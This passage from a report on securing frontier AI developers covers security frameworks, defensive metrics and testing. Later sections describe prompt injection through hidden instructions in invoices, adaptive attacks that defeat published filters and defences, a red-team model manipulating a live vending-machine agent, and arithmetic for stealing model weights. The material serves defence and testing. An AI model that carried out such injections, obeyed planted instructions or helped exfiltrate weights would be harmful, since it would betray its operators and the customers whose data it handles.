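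NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) is looser than either ISO standard. It lists 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A company uses these outcomes to describe its current state and its target, then works to close the gap. The framework is voluntary and comes with no certificate. It works well as a common language for security staff and executives, while ISO/IEC 27001 is better at ensuring that a company is audited again the next year.

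### The Cyber AI Profile

A profile applies the CSF to a particular sector or technology. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all 106 CSF outcomes and adds considerations about AI in three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI for defence, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI. The Profile is written for organisations that already have a security programme and is meant to add only what AI changes.

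Each outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high priority, to address first; 2 for moderate priority; and 3 for "foundational". Megas and colleagues distinguish foundational from low priority because a foundational outcome still matters but may be less urgent. The priorities don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, and Megas and colleagues describe assigning them as subjective, based on observation and expertise.

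| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security training for staff | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access permissions limited to what is necessary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Statements of how much risk is acceptable | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Control of physical access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Improvements from security tests | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The rating of 3 for physical access under Secure fits a frontier developer badly. Physical entry is one of RAND's nine categories of attack on weights, and much of the SL5 draft is about buildings. The rating makes more sense for the Profile's wider audience, which includes restaurants that forecast demand and insurers that set premiums. The rating of 2 under Defend seems to reflect the opportunity to spot intruders in data centres with computer vision more than it reflects a greater danger.

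The Profile still seems to be at the preliminary draft stage, with that draft dated 16 December 2025. At the time, NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026. It then received more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, according to its *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*. The roadmap in that overview also includes a third workshop before the final version. In August, the abstract of Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026) still referred to "the next draft", and no new draft appears to have come out by early December.

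The ratings may not survive into that draft. Commenters found them unclear and asked how NIST had arrived at them. In April, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed four options:

- keep the three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for things that have to come first
- replace the ratings with a scale of how far AI changes the usual practice
- drop them altogether, which NIST prefers

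NIST has good reasons for dropping the priority ratings. A hospital and a shop have different priorities, and a measure that is urgent today may soon be routine. A company that uses two profiles may also find that they rank the same outcome differently. And if the Profile gives a 3 to something a company badly needs, its security staff may struggle to get the money for it.

But security chiefs had told NIST that they already had too much to do and could use help setting priorities. Without ratings, they face 106 outcomes and three columns of considerations. The third option would still give them some help, because how much AI changes a practice varies less between companies than how urgent the practice is. Whatever NIST decides, the invented developer should rank the outcomes using its own risk register.

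NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which marks outcomes where the drafters found nothing specific to AI. NIST gives the example of encrypting stored weights, which is no different from encrypting other stored data. But RAND's SL4 requires weights to be encrypted even while the model is running, which is far from standard. A frontier developer shouldn't take the phrase, or its replacement, as a sign that its existing programme is good enough.

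### Catalogues of controls

NIST SP 800-53 is the largest of the general catalogues, with more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families. US federal agencies must use it, and federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, extend it to contractors, as Mondaq notes. Many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review accounts. The blanks make the catalogue adaptable but, as in the SL5 draft, they also let two companies comply while doing quite different things.

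NIST is also preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI, for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for a general overview and for the predictive-AI overlay. At the beginning of December this was still the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (The project had the less startling name COSAiS until October, when NIST applied an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

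Frontier developers need the overlays for agents and for AI development more than the one for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand. Predictive AI may still be a manageable place to begin. NIST (2025) also suggested mapping SP 800-53 to its existing guidance for AI developers, "resources pending". The overlays draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In November NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy, which concentrates on attacks against agents.

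ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard based on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code assigns duties to roles such as developers and system operators, and separates what they "shall" do from what they "should" do, which makes it easier to audit against than the Cyber AI Profile. It is meant as a baseline for AI systems in general, and staff at a small company can read it in one sitting.

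The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and builds on the association's older matrix for cloud services. It divides responsibility among cloud providers, model providers, application builders and others, which helps when an agent from one company runs another company's model on a third company's servers. Companies can publish self-assessments in the association's STAR registry, and a higher tier relies on an outside audit.

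Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), from 2023, is closer to engineering advice. It links risks such as model theft and prompt injection to controls and to the party that should apply them. Google adds that each agent should have a human controller, limited powers and observable actions. Google has since donated the map of risks and controls to the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which also publishes guidance on supply chains, risk governance and agent design.

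| Document | Author | Scope | Status in December 2026 | Certification | Theft by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC | Managing information security | Published, 2022 edition | Yes | Only if the company's own risk assessment includes it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Managing AI | Published, 2023 edition | Yes | No specific requirement |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | CSF outcomes applied to AI | Preliminary draft | No | No attacker level |
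| SP 800-53 | NIST | Controls for any information system | Published, revision 5 | None of its own, but FedRAMP approval uses it | Many relevant controls, but no target |
| AI overlays | NIST | SP 800-53 adapted to five uses of AI | Outline of one overlay | No | Unclear until drafts appear |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, from the UK code | Baseline for AI models and systems | Published | None of its own | No attacker level |
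| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | AI services, especially in the cloud | Published | Self-assessment or audited tier | Model theft, but no attacker level |
| SAIF and CoSAI guidance | Google; CoSAI | Engineering advice on AI risks | Published, with additions over time | No | Model theft, but no attacker level |

These documents are weakest in the last column. Several cover model theft, but none measures success by whether a state attacker is stopped, so a developer has to use another source to define the attacker it is defending against. The invented developer needs to adopt only some of the eight. It could take its target and most of its controls from RAND's SL3 list and manage them under ISO/IEC 27001. It could then use ISO/IEC 42001 to record harm to outsiders, and the UK code or the AI Controls Matrix to check what it has missed about agents.

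### One requirement in three documents

A company that sells agents should limit the tools each agent can use and log what the agent does with them. All three documents compared here (the Cyber AI Profile, SP 800-53 and the UK code behind EN 304 223) contain some version of this requirement.

Megas and colleagues advise giving agents "only the permissions necessary to carry out their role" and say organisations need "traceability between AI systems and their actions". In SP 800-53, the least-privilege control allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The logging control leaves a blank for "organization-defined event types". The UK code allows an AI system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality". It also requires operators to "log system and user actions", partly so they can investigate incidents.

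The three are worded so similarly that they look interchangeable. Suppose two auditors examine the invented developer's invoice agent. The agent can read invoices, look up suppliers, prepare payments, send email and search the customer's entire file store. It needs the file search in about one job in 200, when an invoice refers to an old contract. The log shows which tool the agent called, when, and whether the call succeeded, but not what the agent asked for or received.

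One auditor accepts the file search because answering questions about old contracts is part of the agent's role. The other rejects it because staff could grant access for the few jobs that need it and withdraw it afterwards. Both readings are defensible under all three documents, because the meaning of "role", "tasks" and "functionality" depends on what the company has decided the agent is for.

Auditors using the two standards could also disagree about the log. One working from the SP 800-53 logging control could well pass it, because the company has defined its event types and records them, while one working from the UK code could fail it because nobody could use it to find out which file had leaked.

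The two auditors would probably agree in easy cases, such as an agent that has an administrator's password or keeps no log. In cases like this one, they would agree most often under SP 800-53, for which NIST also publishes assessment procedures. But part of that agreement comes from the blanks SP 800-53 leaves for the company to fill in, because both auditors can check whether the company logs what it chose to log without asking whether it chose well. The Profile wouldn't yield a verdict, because its considerations are samples, not requirements. These judgements are based on the documents' wording, and having several auditors independently assess the same agent would provide better evidence.

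A company can remove most of the disagreement by writing a tighter control. The invented developer could list the tools that each agent may call, have a separate program block all others, and allow file searches only for jobs a person has approved. It could log the full request and the names of any files returned, keep the log for a year, and remove any tool that an agent hasn't used for 90 days. Two auditors would almost certainly reach the same verdict under these rules. An international standard can't be this specific, because the same rules would be wrong for an agent that repairs servers, and the wording would quickly become outdated. The detail belongs in the company's Statement of Applicability, where the auditor can test whether the company follows its rules and whether they are a reasonable version of the standard.

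### Whether overlapping frameworks only produce paperwork

A company may spend part of its security budget describing the same controls under different frameworks. A customer may ask for ISO/IEC 27001, a government buyer for SP 800-53 and a partner for the AI Controls Matrix. All three cover access permissions, but the wording differs. According to NIST, participants in its consultations asked it not to duplicate existing work and complained that the field had no consistent taxonomy.

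The usual reply is to cross-map the frameworks, recording which of their requirements correspond so that one piece of evidence can serve several. For example, a monthly export listing every tool the invoice agent can use would be relevant to all three documents in the comparison above and to the access controls in ISO/IEC 27001.

Mapping the frameworks to one another can save a lot of work. Suppose the invented developer has to satisfy four frameworks with 100 requirements each, and 60 of the requirements in each framework have counterparts in the other three. Preparing for each framework separately takes 400 pieces of evidence. With a mapping, the developer needs 60 shared pieces and 40 more for each framework, or 220 in all.

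This works only if the requirements match, and many published mappings are loose. In the Cyber AI Profile, the outcome about learning from security tests corresponds to 40 controls in SP 800-53. Twenty of them are the first control in each family, and nearly all of those require written policies and procedures. A company could claim to meet about half the mapped controls by writing policies, without fixing anything after a test. A more careful mapping states whether two requirements are equal, whether one contains the other, or whether they only overlap. NIST has published a method for doing this, but it takes much more work than listing matching numbers.

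AI will probably make the paperwork cheaper. In August 2026 NIST drafted a guide with sample prompts for using AI to compare a company's documents with the CSF outcomes, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. In one use, the AI system drafts a profile of the company's current state from documents and interview notes. The guide warns that its examples are not methods of assessment or assurance, and that qualified people should review the results. That warning matters because a model can write a convincing policy as easily as it can map one to the outcomes, and it can do both without any check of the limiter itself.

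The objection is mostly right about documents, but it largely doesn't apply to evidence from running systems. Writing a fourth version of the access policy doesn't improve security, while exporting the agent's actual permissions can reveal a fault, whichever framework prompted the check. The developer should therefore keep one internal list of controls and record an owner, a source of live evidence and the matching framework numbers for each.

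An error in shared evidence affects every framework that relies on it. If the monthly export misses a tool that an engineer added by hand, the developer will pass all four frameworks on the same mistake, and the passes will look like independent confirmation. Someone should regularly test whether a few agents can call tools that the export doesn't list.

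## Measuring whether controls are in place and work

The hypothetical developer now has one list of controls, each with an owner and a source of live evidence. Its managers can't tell from the list alone whether security has improved since last quarter. They also need numbers that different people would calculate the same way.

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) explains how to define such numbers. NIST publishes it as SP 800-55, and private companies can use it voluntarily. The guide calls a number a "measure" only if it keeps its meaning outside the assessment that produced it. An example is "98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees". A rating of "level 3" isn't a measure, because the 3 stands for a set of qualities. By this definition, RAND's security levels and the coloured squares of a risk matrix aren't measures either.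 Such ratings can still help where no measure is available, and most organisations will use both.

### From a control to a number

Schroeder and colleagues suggest documenting every measure in a standard form so that someone else can repeat the measurement. The table shows the form's main fields, filled in for one control at the invented developer. This control allows only signed code, meaning programs with a cryptographic mark of the company's approval, to run on machines with access to the weights.

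| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can unapproved software run on a machine that can read the weights? |
| Quantity | Percentage of machines with weight access that ran only signed code in the past week |
| Numerator | Machines that enforced the rule all week and logged no unsigned program |
| Denominator | All machines that can connect to the weight store |
| Data source | Logs from each machine, and a network scan to find the machines |
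| Frequency | Collected weekly, reported monthly |
| Target | 100%, with an interim target of 98% by March |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure; someone from the security team collects the data |

The denominator needs the most care. Suppose the company's inventory lists 400 machines and 396 of them pass, which gives 99%. A scan then finds 40 forgotten machines, none of which enforces the rule, and the figure falls to 90%. Security is no worse than before, but a manager who sees only the monthly chart will think it has declined. The developer should therefore mark on the chart when the method of counting machines changed.

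The last row splits the work between two people because Schroeder and colleagues recommend that whoever collects the data should not also own it, to avoid a conflict of interest. They accept that small organisations may not be able to do this. They also distrust incident databases that only a few departments report to. At the invented developer, for example, a research team that never reported incidents would appear to be the safest.

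Starting with every available number is usually a mistake. If a company mainly needs its public website to stay online, the average number of port scans a day (probes for open network entry points) may be accurate but irrelevant to that goal. Schroeder and colleagues advise leaving out any number that doesn't directly show how a control performs or track a material risk.

### Four types of measure

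The guide sorts measures into four types. The filter that stops the invented developer's agents from emailing unapproved addresses can illustrate all of them:

- Implementation: the percentage of agents that have the filter switched on.
- Effectiveness: the percentage of invoices with hidden instructions that still lead to a leak.
- Efficiency, which in this guide mostly means speed: the hours between an alert and someone switching the agent off.
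- Impact: the money the filter saves, or the customers' trust it preserves.

Implementation measures are process measures. Organisations normally start with them and never stop using them entirely, because they record which controls are in place. Effectiveness measures are closer to outcome measures, but they rely on counting attacks, and real attacks may be too rare to provide enough data.

The developer expected its agents to meet four malicious invoices a year, each with a 25% chance of causing a leak. Even with no filter, the chance of a year without a leak is $0.75^4$, or about 32%. With a filter that prevents three-quarters of leaks, it rises to about 77%. One year without a leak is therefore weak evidence that the filter works. The developer would learn much more by planting a few hundred malicious invoices itself.

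Executives tend to ask for impact measures, since these show most directly what security is worth to the business. The guide's general example, the share of the budget spent on security controls, is a poor one because a company can double that share without stopping any more attacks.

### Ten measures for a frontier developer

These ten measures would suit the invented developer, and their targets are also invented. "Standing" rights are rights someone holds all the time, not just for one task.

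| Measure | Type | Target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with weight access that run only signed code | Implementation | 100% | The count omits machines that nobody has found, and signed code can have flaws |
| Accounts with standing administrator rights on the weight servers | Implementation | 2, for emergencies | Staff may switch to temporary rights that renew automatically |
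| Agent actions logged with the full request and result | Implementation | 99.9% | The missing 0.1% may all come from one powerful tool |
| Most data to leave the weight servers in any one day | Effectiveness | 20 gigabytes | The limiter can't count data that bypasses it |
| Staged thefts of a dummy file that succeed (an attack success rate) | Effectiveness | Under 5% | Weak attackers make any defence look good |
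| Confirmed intrusions that an outsider noticed first | Effectiveness | 0 | The figure is also 0 when nobody notices anything |
| Time from intrusion to detection | Efficiency | 95% within 3 days | Intrusions that nobody finds have no detection time |
| Time from detection to containment | Efficiency | 95% within 2 days | Staff may close an incident while the attacker still has a way in |
| Time from detection to a verified fix | Efficiency | 95% within 14 days | The check may cover only the exact attack that revealed the fault |
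| Yearly cost of security incidents | Impact | Under $1 million | It leaves out harm to people who never send the company a bill |

Several of these measures are useful mainly in pairs. For example, a low number of intrusions that outsiders noticed first is a good sign only if the company also catches thefts staged as tests.

The time to a verified fix covers one fault in one company's systems. Adaptation lag is the time from the discovery of a new kind of attack to a tested defence against it, and is usually longer.

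### How long it takes to copy the weights

A target of three days for detection means little until someone works out what a thief can do in three days. For weights, the sum is simple. If the file has $S$ bytes and leaves at $r$ bits a second, copying it takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

Two terabytes are $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the copy takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. No security team reliably detects and stops an intruder that quickly. At 1 megabit a second the copy takes about 185 days, so the team has time to act. If detection and containment together take 12 days, the thief leaves with

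$$\frac{12}{185} \approx 6.5\%$$

of the weights, or about 130 gigabytes. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware cap at SL5.

The developer's own limit of 20 gigabytes a day is a little under 2 megabits a second. Over 12 days it would let out 240 gigabytes, or 12%. To lose no more than 5%, or 100 gigabytes, the managers can lower the limit to about 8 gigabytes a day, still twice the roughly 4 gigabytes that the agents' output takes up. Or they can keep the limit and cut detection and containment to five days in total, which is the basis for the table's targets of three days and two days. An incomplete copy usually won't run as a model, but a thief who keeps the first part can come back for the rest.

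All of this assumes that the thief copies the file as it is, through one exit that the company controls. Dropping any of those assumptions helps the thief:

- Compression. If the weights use 16 bits per number and the thief first rounds them to 4 bits, at some cost in quality, the file shrinks to a quarter. The copy then takes 46 days at 1 megabit a second, and 12 days are enough for 26% of it.
- Several exits. If each of the 25 outgoing connections has its own limit of 1 megabit a second and the thief uses them all, the whole file is gone in 7.4 days. The limit has to apply to the total.
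- Physical removal. A drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket.
- Insiders. An engineer who can change the limiter's settings can also raise the limit for half an hour.

The result is therefore a best case for the defender and applies to only one route. It is still worth calculating because it shows which detection times would be too long even if everything else worked.

### Why averages hide the danger

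That calculation uses a single detection time of 12 days, but real detection times vary widely. One indicator in Schroeder and colleagues' guide is mean time to detect, the average time a problem exists before anyone finds it. Suppose the developer stages 20 thefts in a year, and its staff find 12 after one day, six after two days and two after 120 days. The last column shows how much data a real thief would have taken before detection at 20 gigabytes a day.

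| Statistic | Detection time | Share of the weights lost |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 day | 1% |
| Mean | 13.2 days | 13% |
| 95th percentile | 120 days | 100% |

The median theft looks harmless, and the mean looks worrying but tolerable. However, no theft in the exercise was close to the mean, since 18 would have taken 1% or 2% and two would have taken everything. The slow cases matter most for an asset that a company can lose only once, and of the three figures, only the 95th percentile shows them.

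The 95th percentile also needs more data than an average does. With 20 staged thefts, it depends on the two that took longest to detect. If one theft in ten takes a long time to detect, a series of 20 will include none of these about 12% of the time, and the developer will report an excellent figure by luck. The developer should publish the number of trials next to the percentile.

Undetected thefts distort the average further. If the two slow thefts had never been detected and the staff had left them out, the mean would have fallen from 13.2 days to 1.3, even though detection had got worse. In a staged theft, the testers know when it began, so they can count a missed one as "longer than the test". The company can't do this for real intrusions, which is a good reason to report staged and real cases separately.

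### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Suppose a security team's bonus depends on containing incidents within 24 hours on average. In one quarter, it contains eight incidents in 10 hours each and two in 100 hours each, so the average is 28 hours and the team misses the target.

The same ten incidents happen the next quarter, but the staff close the two difficult ones after 20 hours each. When the attackers reappear, the staff open two new incidents, which take 80 hours each. The work still totals 280 hours, but spread over 12 incidents instead of ten, so the average drops to 23.3 hours and everyone gets the bonus. The attackers are inside the network for just as long as before, or longer if anyone stopped looking for them in between.

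This can happen without dishonesty, because an analyst has to judge whether an incident is over, and a tired one with a deadline will tend to decide that it is. Schroeder and colleagues mention two other measures that can mislead. A badly designed phishing test, in which a company sends its own staff fake malicious emails, may produce a better score because the emails are easy to recognise. The number of known vulnerabilities depends on how well someone looked, so the easiest way to reduce it is to scan less.

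Targets are worth keeping, since people seldom act on a number without one, but the developer can make the number harder to manipulate. It could start the clock at the attacker's first recorded action and stop it only when someone outside the response team confirms that the attacker is out. If the incident reopens within 90 days, the original clock would keep running. The developer could also have an outsider reinvestigate ten randomly chosen closed incidents. If the team had closed a fifth of all incidents too early, the sample would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Not tying bonuses to the measure would help more than any of these steps, though executives may not like it.

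### Whether measures predict breaches

A company could measure its security honestly and still measure the wrong things. Researchers have tried for decades to find out which security metrics correlate with fewer breaches. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed much of the work on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008 and classified it by what it quantified, what it assumed and how it was validated. The validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear", even though they drew on computer science, economics and reliability theory.

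In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack objected that the hypothesis under test was too broad. Numbers can't correctly represent all of a person's health either, but many aspects of health are usefully measurable. This seems right, and it suggests a more modest hypothesis, that some security measures might predict some breaches, as blood pressure helps to predict strokes.

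In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked security controls to incidents or losses at real organisations. They extracted 128 variables. The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top instead of pooling the numbers.

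Across the studies, reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system an attacker can reach) ranked first. In a study of questionnaires and insurance claims by the broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. For the next best control, tight management of administrator rights, the figure was 2.92. Installing security updates quickly ranked second across the studies. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely.

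A study of Microsoft accounts found that multifactor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. But in Marsh's study of whole organisations, it came last of the 11 controls, at 1.44. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients may face attackers who can get round it. They conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. A frontier developer should therefore prefer measures of degree, such as the number of days it takes to install an update, to a yes or no.

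A survey of firms in Israel found that six easy measures, including a strong password policy and up-to-date software, had a large effect together. Among firms that had all six, 42% reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% of the other firms. But the firms reported their own controls and attacks, and a firm that can't detect attacks has fewer to report.

An organization's size often predicts how many security incidents it has better than its security measures do. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Tens of security indicators explained another 3%. Any comparison of breach counts between a large AI developer and a small one would first have to adjust for size.

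Few of the 18 studies were designed to show cause and effect. One found that 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help restore lost files, so the likely explanation is that well-run companies both adopt it and recover better. Good management could also explain the results for hardening. Insurers also tend to study what they can scan from outside, so there is little evidence on whether internal controls work. Woods and Seymour both hold positions at Coalition, whose claims data are part of the review. This conflict of interest is less worrying because their main findings favour routine maintenance over products that a company could sell.

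A newer analysis from Marsh has the same strengths and weaknesses. According to Computer Weekly, Marsh compared self-assessments from thousands of organisations with their claims histories, but too much had changed since its 2023 study to compare the two studies directly. *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that organisations that regularly practise their breach response were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. If 10 in 100 firms would otherwise have such an event in a given year, a 13% reduction would lower that to 8.7.

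The finding is odd because companies use a response plan only after a break-in, as Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) acknowledges. Practice may help companies stop small intrusions before they lead to a claim, or companies that hold drills may be more careful about everything. The data can't separate these explanations, so a developer that holds drills only because of the 13% may not get the benefit. According to Beard's *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls* (2025), Marsh's report also stresses "comprehensive deployment and proper configuration", which fits the earlier evidence on multifactor login.

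It is doubtful that much of this applies to model weights. The studies mostly cover insurance claims, ransomware and infected machines at ordinary companies. If a state quietly copies a model, the owner has nothing to claim for. Frontier developers would also produce too few claims to study. One insurer in the review had an average claims frequency of 0.12%. If that is a yearly rate and it held for frontier developers, ten of them would produce one claim about every 83 years. They surely attract more attacks than the insurer's average client, but even at 20 times the rate, researchers would wait about four years for each claim. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* describes a similar gap at the national level, where governments lack the metrics to tell whether cybersecurity is improving or which practices to prioritize.

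The hypothetical developer has good enough evidence to justify hardening its systems and tracking how fast it installs updates, both of which also make technical sense. There is no comparable evidence for hardware limits or weight enclaves because no insurer has claims data on companies that use them, so the developer has to pay someone to attack those controls to find out whether they work.

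## Testing against attackers who adapt

The hypothetical developer can test its defence against malicious invoices cheaply. Its staff write 300 invoices containing hidden instructions, run the agent on each and count the leaks. This gives them an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach their goal.

If none of the 300 invoices causes a leak, the leak rate is 0%. But the people who wrote the invoices probably know the filter well, so the test covers only attacks they had already thought of. A real attacker would send an invoice, see it fail and change it.

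### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences for language models. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden help from the model. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their inventors' own tests. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work and improved it by trial and error. The improved attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

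One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text, to keep the model on task. Ready-made attacks from a public test set beat it as little as 1% of the time, while attacks tuned to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained on examples of attacks, ready-made attacks succeeded 2% of the time and tuned attacks 96%. Tuned attacks also got past three filters that scan text for attacks more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth 71% of the time.

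Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in the study, and one of the filters is a Google product, so the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They also checked the attacks by hand. However, they gave the attacker a lot of computing power. When testing filters, they also let the attacking program see the filter's confidence score on each attempt, which a live service wouldn't normally reveal. The results therefore refute the claim that these defences stop a capable attacker, but they don't show how often a fraudster would succeed in a single afternoon. Nasr and colleagues still see filters as a useful layer of defence because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

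Fixed tests also tend to use single-step attacks. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 agents against longer attacks, using a program that chose each step based on what earlier steps had revealed. More than 68% of these attacks got past the defences. Attacks with five steps across five environments caused damage 4.8 times as severe as fixed single-step tests suggested. I'd treat the 4.8 as rough, because a language model both simulated the environments and judged which steps had succeeded.

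A newer defence did well in both kinds of test, though not equally well. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit an agent's actions based on the user's request and how similar jobs usually go. Attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on three sets of tests. On a fourth, where an AI agent had generated the attacks, the defence cut their success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. The tasks and the underlying model also differed in the fourth test, so the attacks may account for only part of the gap between its result and the others.

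### Designing a better test

A good test begins with a written description of the attacker's knowledge, goal and budget. The attacker's knowledge can change the result considerably. One of the 12 defences relies on a hidden check. Nasr and colleagues beat this defence 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and former employees remember them.

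The developer of the invoice agent could write that the attacker knows how the filter works, wants at least one file from a customer's store, and has 40 hours, 1,000 attempts and $5,000. After each attempt, the testers then have to show the attacker what a real one would see, such as whether the agent replied, and let the attacker change anything before the next attempt.

The budget should include practice on copies of the system. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. In one trial, GPT‑Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation first, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals by cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. A cap on failed attempts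 at the live machine would have done little to stop this attack, because most of the failures happened in the simulation.

The test also has to measure harm, because a success rate counts every success equally. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against one version of the invoice agent, and each success exposes a whole file store at a cost of $400,000. Against another version, 6% succeed, but it can open only the files for the current job, so each success costs $20,000. The expected loss per attack is $8,000 for the first version and $1,200 for the second, so the second is safer even though attacks succeed against it three times as often.

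Finally, the testers measure how much the defence hinders legitimate users. An agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero but is useless to customers. Du and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks and the share it completes under attack. The second share has to be measured separately from the attack success rate, because an agent can pay the right invoice and leak a file in the same run without the customer noticing anything wrong.

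Even a small error rate can create a lot of work when attacks are rare. If the developer's agents process 10,000 invoices a day and the filter wrongly holds 1% of them, staff have to review 100 harmless invoices a day. At five minutes each, that is a full-time job. Over a year, staff would review 36,500 false alarms and perhaps four real attacks, and they would probably start approving held invoices without reading them.

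Du and colleagues soften this problem by not blocking every unusual action. Their system sets limits on measures such as the number of tool calls, each at a level that 95% of normal runs stay within. When a run exceeds a limit, the system only prompts the agent to reconsider. OpenAI also checked that its training against GPT-Red hadn't made its models refuse more legitimate requests. It reports that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones.

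### What a number of attempts can show

The calculation for RAND's 20 amateurs works for any number of attempts. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can make that many attempts in minutes, so a persistent attacker can usually get in even when the success rate per attempt looks close to zero. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

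The same formula shows what the developer can conclude from its 300 harmless invoices. It needs the highest $p$ at which 300 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 1%. (When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.) The rate could still be just under 1%, in which case an attacker who made 100 attempts would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

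Tests on a company's own network give less certain results because each attempt costs far more, which limits how many the company can run. The developer's target is for fewer than 5% of staged thefts to succeed. If it stages 20 in a year and stops them all, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. It would need 59 staged thefts without a success to show with 95% confidence that it had met the target.

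These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by learning from failures. If $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the formula becomes

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_k)$$

If an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success per attempt, but after 50 failures works out what the filter looks for and reaches 10%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.7%. It would be 63% if the rate stayed at 1%. An attacker who succeeds once can also reuse the method on every other customer with the same agent, so the next attempt may be almost certain to work.

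Differences between targets have the opposite effect. If half of the agents are immune and 2% of attempts succeed against the other half, the average success rate is still 1%. But at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds only 43% of the time, because more attempts don't help against an immune agent.

Published results for Anthropic's models show how far off the simple formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The technology news site VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) operating a computer through the screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for the two later models from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, the document a developer publishes on a new model's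 tests.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
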